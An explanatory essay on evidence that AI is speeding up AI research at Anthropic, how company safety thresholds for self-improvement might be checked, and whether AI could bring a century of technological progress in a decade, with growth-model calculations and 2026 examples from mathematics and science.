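The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up.

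| Quantity at Anthropic | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|
| Overall rate of improvement, in METR's judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, since October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The part due to AI, calculated from METR's figures | about 1.7 |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | about 12 |

The third figure comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project. A factor of 1.7 from AI multiplied by about 1.15 from everything else gives roughly 2.

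A company may move only twice as fast even when its staff feel twelve times as productive. Suppose a project takes six months of coding and six months of other work. If AI makes the coding twelve times faster, the project takes six and a half months instead of twelve, a speed-up of 1.85 times. Even instant coding would only halve the total time, as readers pointed out in a LessWrong discussion of a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa.

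Self-reports are also unreliable. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them. METR treated the twelvefold figure, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence.

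The index figures have weaknesses too. METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Progress may also have been unusually slow during the reference period, which would make later progress look fast. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, so its progress could have sped up even if progress at the leading edge of AI did not.

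The shape of the change is also uncertain. From Anthropic's released models alone, one can argue that capability jumped once, with the Mythos models, and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models that METR included make a single jump less plausible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. These possibilities are hard to tell apart with a year of data from a few models, and none of them shows that the speed-up factor is still rising.

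Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it from the public version of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said publishing it could help competitors go faster. He agreed with many of the report's conclusions and wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

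Revenue is harder to inflate than a test score, and its growth has also sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Much of this acceleration has the same explanation as the early growth of British cotton. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth rate changed.

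Despite these doubts, METR's report changed many forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a factor of 1.7 puts AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that some of them helped write. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

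A constant twofold speed-up would fall far short of those forecasts, which require AI's contribution to keep growing. That contribution is still uneven. In OpenAI's data, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

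### When would a company's safety threshold be crossed?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used the speed of AI progress to define when they need stronger safeguards. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined its highest level of AI self-improvement partly as developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

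Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models had not reached its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read METR's report and thought that the models apparently had. The figures don't show who is right, because the plausible range of 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below two.

The two sides may also be using different reference rates. In a 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic compared progress with the average from early 2018 to early 2024, a period in which, by its estimate, effective compute grew about 35-fold a year. Making two years of progress in one would therefore mean growth of about 1,200-fold in that year. METR instead compared test scores with those of 2024 and 2025. A company could therefore be twice as fast by only one of these definitions.

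It is also hard to decide how much of the speed-up to attribute to AI. If the threshold counts only AI's contribution, the estimate is 1.7 instead of 2, and it depends on METR's guess of 80%. OpenAI's threshold has a different problem, because a company decides for itself what counts as a new generation of models.

Companies have also judged their own progress on evidence that outsiders could not see. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that the argument overlooked how much research could speed up before AI fully automated it. METR got much better access later in the year, but only because Anthropic invited it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)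 points out that such access still depends on each company's policies.

OpenAI released figures showing how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and suggested that other companies do the same, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. If every company regularly reported its models' perplexity on the same unpublished texts, outsiders could see whether improvement was speeding up without learning how the companies achieved it. But perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and much recent progress has come from later stages.

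A workable check would set the tests, the scale and the reference period before anyone knew the results. Independent evaluators would then run the tests on every major internal model, including unreleased ones, and report a best estimate with its range of uncertainty. They would need to repeat this several times a year, because a company that waited for a full year of data could make two years' worth of progress before it could confirm the speedup.

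## Could AI bring a century of technological progress in a decade?

AI could bring well over a century of technological progress in a decade if a shortage of thinking is the main thing holding research back, according to the growth equation that economists use for research. If research also needs experiments and equipment that thinking can't replace, the same equation gives less than twenty years of progress in that decade. In 2026, AI proved famous theorems in mathematics, which doesn't require experiments, but many scientists who used AI ended up with more hypotheses than they could test.

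### Two forecasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. In 2025 Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought claimed that AI would probably bring a century of progress in technology as a whole within a decade.

Both forecasts cover a decade that begins after AI reaches a certain level of ability, not at publication. Amodei's begins with "powerful AI", by which he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought this could happen as early as 2026. AI has since met one of his tests by proving unsolved theorems, but METR still found it weak at research tasks that need judgement, so his decade has probably not begun.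 MacAskill and Moorhouse's begins soon after AI does as much research as all human researchers put together. They think this is likely within twenty years and could happen within ten.

The forecasts also use different reference rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the average rate of the past century, while Amodei uses the progress human biologists would have made without AI. If biology would have slowed down without AI, his 100 years contain less progress than 100 years at the past rate.

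### How much research does a century take?

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure technology by TFP and use the same idea production function as Nicholas Bloom's team. They set λ (how much extra researchers add) at 0.75 and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) at 2.4. They assume that research effort normally grows 4% a year. Steady TFP growth is then 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century of growth at that rate multiplies TFP by 1.0125¹⁰⁰, which is about 3.5. Reaching the same multiple in ten years takes growth of about 13% a year.

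A century of progress would be much larger or smaller at a different reference rate. The table compares their rate with two of Robert Gordon's figures for the United States.

| Reference rate | TFP growth in a century | Yearly growth needed to do it in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40% a year (2004–2014) | 1.5-fold | 4% |
| 1.25% a year (Forethought) | 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 1.89% a year (1920–1970) | 6.5-fold | 21% |

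Forethought calculates the research needed for its version in three steps:

1. TFP has to grow ten times as fast from the start. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so this takes 21.5 times the effort, because 21.5^0.75 is 10.
2. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast as usual. To keep up, research effort has to grow 40% a year instead of 4%, which makes it 29 times larger over the decade.
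3. Together these make 21.5 × 29, or about 620 times the original effort.

This estimate is somewhat too low because it assumes that the 21.5-fold jump happens on the first day and adds the 40% only once a year. If research effort grows smoothly from its present level, it has to multiply about 2,700-fold over the decade, or 2.2-fold every year. Human research effort has never grown nearly that fast. Growing 2,700-fold at 4% a year takes about 200 years.

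### Ten million times as much research

AI could supply the extra effort because companies can copy it. Forethought measures AI research effort by how many human researchers, working remotely, would make the same contribution. In its conservative scenario, three things happen in the decade after AI matches human researchers:

- Companies can't make their training runs any larger, because they run out of power.
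- Better algorithms let the same chips do 2.5 times as much research each year, or 10,000 times as much after ten years.
- The amount of computing power available for running AI doubles every year, a 1,000-fold rise.

Multiplying the last two gives a ten-million-fold rise, or fivefold a year. In the aggressive scenario, a software feedback loop (AI that improves AI) and larger training runs raise effort 25-fold a year. One later passage gives the conservative rise as ten-billion-fold, a thousand times the figure in the paper's table, but the paper calculates the amount of progress from the smaller figure.

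That calculation gives TFP about 50 times higher after ten years, or more than 300 years of progress. The equation also has an exact solution. If research effort grows at a steady percentage rate and multiplies by R in ten years,

(final TFP ÷ starting TFP)^β = 1 + 10 × β × 0.0125 × (R^λ − 1) ÷ (λ × ln R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With R at ten million, TFP rises 33-fold, which is 280 years of progress. Forethought's 50 is close to what you get by applying each year's closing level of effort to the entire year, a shortcut that Kurzweil also seems to have taken.

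Both figures are far above a century, and they stay there when the inputs change. The conservative scenario is a little odd, because a power shortage stops training runs from growing but doesn't stop companies from running AI on 1,000 times as much computing power. But even with no growth in computing power, the 10,000-fold gain from better algorithms would produce about 126 years of progress. That gain doesn't seem too high for AI, since the price of reaching a given test score has recently fallen 13-fold a year. The uncertainty about λ also makes little difference. If λ is 1, the historical data imply a β of about 3.1, and a ten-million-fold rise produces about 310 years of progress instead of 280.

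A bigger worry is that the equation's values for λ and β come from a period in which American research effort rose 23-fold, and Forethought applies them to a ten-million-fold rise. The world has about ten million researchers, so the scenario ends with the equivalent of 100 trillion researchers, more than 10,000 for every person alive. We have no evidence about how much research effort on that scale would add to technological progress.

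MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this problem in a footnote, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Suppose AI researchers start with the work that is easiest to divide up. Eventually there is little left for extra researchers to do except wait for experiments that have to happen in order. The footnote represents this with a logarithm:

growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)

Here A is TFP, S is research effort and θ is a constant. Ten times the effort multiplies growth by 5.6 in the original equation, but adds a fixed number of percentage points in this one. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then lifts TFP growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times the starting rate. The paper concedes that this is close enough to ten that its case "no longer seems clear".

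The result is weaker than that, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort rises smoothly, growth averages seven times its starting rate, so the decade contains 70 years of progress. This calculation also leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Including that effect, with β at 2.4, reduces the total to about 38 years.

### Can thinking replace equipment?

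Researchers also need laboratories, materials and people to handle them. In another footnote, Forethought splits research effort into thinking and physical inputs:

research effort = thinking^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that goes to labour. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the conservative scenario still yields about 170 years of progress. But this formula assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. It implies that a laboratory that lost 99% of its equipment could get the same results by doing about seven times as much thinking. That may be true of a group studying economic theory, but not of one testing vaccines.

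The economist Charles Jones, one of Nicholas Bloom's co-authors, emphasises the opposite case. He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If research needs every one of its tasks, the tasks that AI can't do will limit the total however well it does the others. A simple formula for this is

research effort = 1 ÷ (0.7 ÷ thinking + 0.3 ÷ physical inputs)

with both inputs starting at 1. Unlimited thinking then removes the first term and raises research effort to 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3 times its starting level. The limit has the same cause as in the software project where instant coding only halved the total time. To make any project ten times faster, at most a tenth of the original work can stay at its old speed.

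The table shows how much these assumptions matter. AI's thinking grows ten-million-fold in every row, and every row except the first comes from solving the equations with smoothly rising effort.

| Assumption | TFP after ten years | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's own calculation | about 50-fold | over 300 |
| The same assumptions, solved exactly | 33-fold | 280 |
| Physical inputs fixed, but thinking can replace them | 8.5-fold | 170 |
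| Logarithmic returns, ideas don't get harder to find | 2.4-fold | 70 |
| Logarithmic returns, ideas get harder to find | 1.6-fold | 38 |
| Physical inputs fixed, and thinking can't replace them | 1.3-fold | 18 at most |

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. It could also search existing data for things that people missed, and simulate some experiments instead of running them. They add that companies could move workers into laboratories and later replace them with robots. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader similarly argues that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold.

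These are good reasons to doubt the bottom row, since physical inputs would not stay fixed. But under the weak-link formula, even a tenfold increase in physical capacity over the decade would only raise progress from 18 years to about 36. A full century of progress would require physical capacity to grow more than 600-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Forethought expects something like this, an "industrial explosion" in which robots build factories that make more robots. If weak links limit progress, a century of it in a decade would therefore require both explosions to happen in that decade, and physical industry has so far grown far more slowly than AI.

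Real research is probably somewhere between the two formulas, and differs by subject. Some experiments are necessary, but researchers can use good theory to decide which others to skip.

### Why medicine might still speed up tenfold

Amodei doesn't use a growth model. He argues from how biologists have made their most important discoveries. By his estimate, about one major new tool or technique a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR or a better microscope, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for these reasons:

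- A small number of people make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck.
- People could have made many of them earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
- Many came from small projects that few people thought promising, so large budgets were not essential.
- Most don't depend on each other, so researchers could work on many at once.

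The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks, because researchers spent some of the 25 years gathering data that even a much cleverer biologist would have needed. They worked out what CRISPR does for bacteria partly by comparing it with the genomes of viruses, which they first had to sequence.

Amodei accepts that such delays limit the speed of progress. Cells and animals take time to grow, and some experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could bring 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks each discovery takes some minimum time, but researchers could pursue a huge number in parallel.

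That makes the minimum time crucial. Suppose researchers start ten times as many projects, with the same success rate. Treatments would keep arriving at the old rate until the first new projects finished, and then arrive ten times as fast.

| Time from starting a project to a usable treatment | Years' worth of new treatments in the first ten years |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 28 |
| 4 years | 64 |
| 2 years | 82 |
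| 1 year | 91 |

If researchers start projects ten times as fast, a decade brings close to a century's worth of treatments only if each project takes a year or two. Amodei assumes about one year, and gives the COVID-19 vaccines as evidence. He also argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and detecting so small a benefit takes a very large trial. As a rule of thumb, a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients.

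This is a plausible way to shorten trials, but the vaccines are a favourable example, because the virus was spreading fast and much of the science was ready. By contrast, a trial of whether an anti-ageing drug lets people live to 150 might take decades. Amodei proposes finding reliable biological signs of ageing that respond sooner, but researchers would first have to show that changing those signs lengthens life.

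Some of his predictions also go beyond a century of ordinary progress. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling about 2% a year and suggests that compressed progress could cut them by 95% or more. At 2% a year, death rates fall by 87% in a century and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95%. He also expects human lifespan to double, reasoning that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. As he acknowledges, that earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, and slowing ageing is a different problem.

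Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* attributes many of the remaining delays in drug development to policy and operations rather than science. In that project, Claude designed small proteins that attach to chosen targets, which has usually taken engineers months per target. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that this physical testing still takes weeks, whatever software designed the protein.

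### Can mathematics make up for medicine?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that slow experiments in some fields need not prevent rapid technological progress overall, because overall progress is an average across fields. They think the world could make a century of progress in a decade even if medicine and particle physics made none, as long as fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly enough.

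Average progress can be ten times as fast only if those fields make up a large part of the average or speed up enormously. Suppose they have a weight of 20% and everything else continues at its normal speed. They then have to progress 46 times as fast as before, because 0.2 × 46 + 0.8 × 1 = 10. If their weight is 10%, they have to progress 91 times as fast.

Fields that speed up may also come to make up a smaller share of the economy. When something becomes much cheaper and people don't want much more of it, they spend a smaller share of their income on it. Farming became far more productive over the twentieth century and fell to less than 1% of the American economy. Forethought admits in a footnote that this makes it hard to infer TFP growth from progress in particular fields.

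The averaging argument also changes what the forecast means. Someone with Alzheimer's disease wants to know whether medicine will advance by a century, and a hundredfold advance in mathematics would not help them unless doctors could turn it into a treatment. Amodei's narrower forecast is more useful to them because progress in another subject can't make it come true.

### What AI did for science in 2026

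Mathematics is the closest thing to a test of what thinking alone can do. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A computer can check the proof line by line, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

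Four days after the proof appeared, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). The company had already posted 722 manuscripts in October, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of an error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

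These results are hard to convert into years of progress. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, but its proof isn't 167 years of progress, because mathematicians might otherwise have found one in 2030 or not until 2200. OpenAI's model also made no reported progress on most of the roughly 4,000 problems it received, although it got only one prompt for most of them. Still, solving several famous problems within weeks is far faster than the normal pace of mathematics, and a tenfold speed-up in the field no longer looks far-fetched.

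Other sciences are harder to speed up. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) writes that most science, unlike mathematics, depends on data that someone has to collect and check. He describes how he began looking for problems that suited Claude instead of giving it the ones he wanted to solve. He produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*. Claude's findings were often correct but uninteresting until experts redirected it. An ecologist told him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped turn it into a better model.

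José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024 he described the problem to Google's AI system Co-Scientist, which had no access to his unpublished result. Within two days it returned five explanations and ranked the team's own hypothesis first, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*. Having the idea at the start would have saved the team years, but they would still have needed experiments to find out which of the five explanations was right. The AI could also draw on research that other biologists had published since the team began.

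Surveys and usage data suggest that AI mostly helps scientists at their desks:

- Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.
- A spring 2026 survey of 300 people in the life-science industry asked where AI was delivering value. In R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, 54% named regulatory documents and reporting, and 1% named laboratory experiments.
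- Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average.

Saving seven hours a week is useful, but it speeds up research only slightly. If someone who works 45 hours a week can now do the same work in 38, they can do about 1.2 times as much research in a week. The scientists also estimated the seven hours themselves, and programmers have badly misjudged how much time AI saved them.

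The same survey found signs that testing is a bottleneck. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 12 hypotheses a year and could test 10. If AI helps it think of 30, it can still test only 10, and its backlog grows by 20 a year instead of 2. The extra ideas can still help, because the laboratory can pick the best 10 of 30 to test, but the gain depends on how well it can tell good hypotheses from bad ones before testing them.

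In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of the scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But they were all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they probably liked AI more than most scientists do. Their answers also don't show whether they expected discovery to become 10% faster or ten times faster.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) is a rare attempt to quantify the speed-up, based on 207,000 research sessions. It estimates that AI could eventually multiply scientific output by up to 16 times, and that current technology could roughly double it in subjects that rely on computing, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, the subjects that matter most for Amodei's forecast. Anthropic sells the product it studied. The 16-fold increase is the top of its range, and is possible only if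 no more than about 6% of the original work stays at its old speed.

### Could AI slow science down?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025) that speeding up research might even slow progress. The number of scientific papers has grown enormously over the past century without a matching rise in major discoveries. If scientists are already producing papers faster than anyone can read, check and build on them, using AI to produce more will make the problem worse. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth.

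They also worry that AI will make it too easy to work with a bad theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could improve their predictions by adding more circles to the planets' paths. With powerful prediction software, they could have kept doing this for longer, with less reason to look for a better theory.

Events at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals review them, support the first worry. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In October, as a stopgap response to AI, the site limited each person to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) explains that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

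Judged by the number of papers, science would seem to have doubled its speed in two years. The moderators' experience suggests that much of the increase in papers didn't reflect faster progress. But this doesn't show that science slowed down, since good papers can increase along with weak ones. Weak papers do the most damage where readers can't easily tell them from good ones. Mathematicians can let a computer check a proof, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis, while a biologist may need months in the laboratory to find out whether a claim is true.

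Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against AI that helps people write papers than against the AI that Amodei has in mind, which would also plan experiments, check results and look for better theories. Blekhman's doubts in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* are about present-day AI. Co-Scientist and Robin, a similar system, did in hours the reading and analysis that would take a team weeks or months, but this is only one stage of research.

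### What if technology speeds up and people don't?

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate their forecast by imagining that everything invented or discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. In their scenario, the time between 1925 and each event is a tenth of what it really was.

| Event | Date in the compressed decade |
|---|---|
| First nonstop flight across the Pacific | late 1925 |
| Discovery of nuclear fission | mid-1926 |
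| Start of the Manhattan Project | October 1926 |
| First atomic bomb test | early 1927 |
| Cuban Missile Crisis | late 1928 |
| First people on the Moon | mid-1929 |

If the events of the 20th century had happened ten times faster, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and the atomic bomb would have followed about 200 days after physicists discovered fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the talks, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

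The danger comes from speeding up technology without also speeding up how people think, talk and negotiate. If all of these became ten times as fast, the same events would happen, only sooner. Forethought compares speeding up technology alone to living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In that scenario, new weapons and medicines would arrive at their historical pace, but everyone would have a tenth of the time to understand them.

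Many institutions also work to fixed timetables. In late 2020 the committee advising American regulators on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine met almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulators must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology were moving ten times as fast, 15 days would contain as much change as five months do now. A president's four-year term would contain 40 years of change at today's pace, and a child's schooling from age five to eighteen would contain 130 years.

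MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI advisers could help people decide faster and better, but that human brains and official schedules would still limit the gains. Their example may also overstate the problem, because it compresses crises that politics caused as well as those that technology made possible, and faster invention wouldn't necessarily make governments quarrel ten times as often.

Slow decisions would also delay the technology itself. Inventions raise TFP only once people use them, which has often taken decades. If AI produced a century's worth of inventions in a decade, TFP might therefore grow by much less than a century's worth in that decade.

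The delay would vary by technology. A new drug has to wait for trials and approval, and a power station needs planning permission, but a company can release software to a billion people in a day, and an army can adopt a weapon in secret. If AI speeds up invention equally in all these areas, the inventions that need the least outside approval will come into use first.
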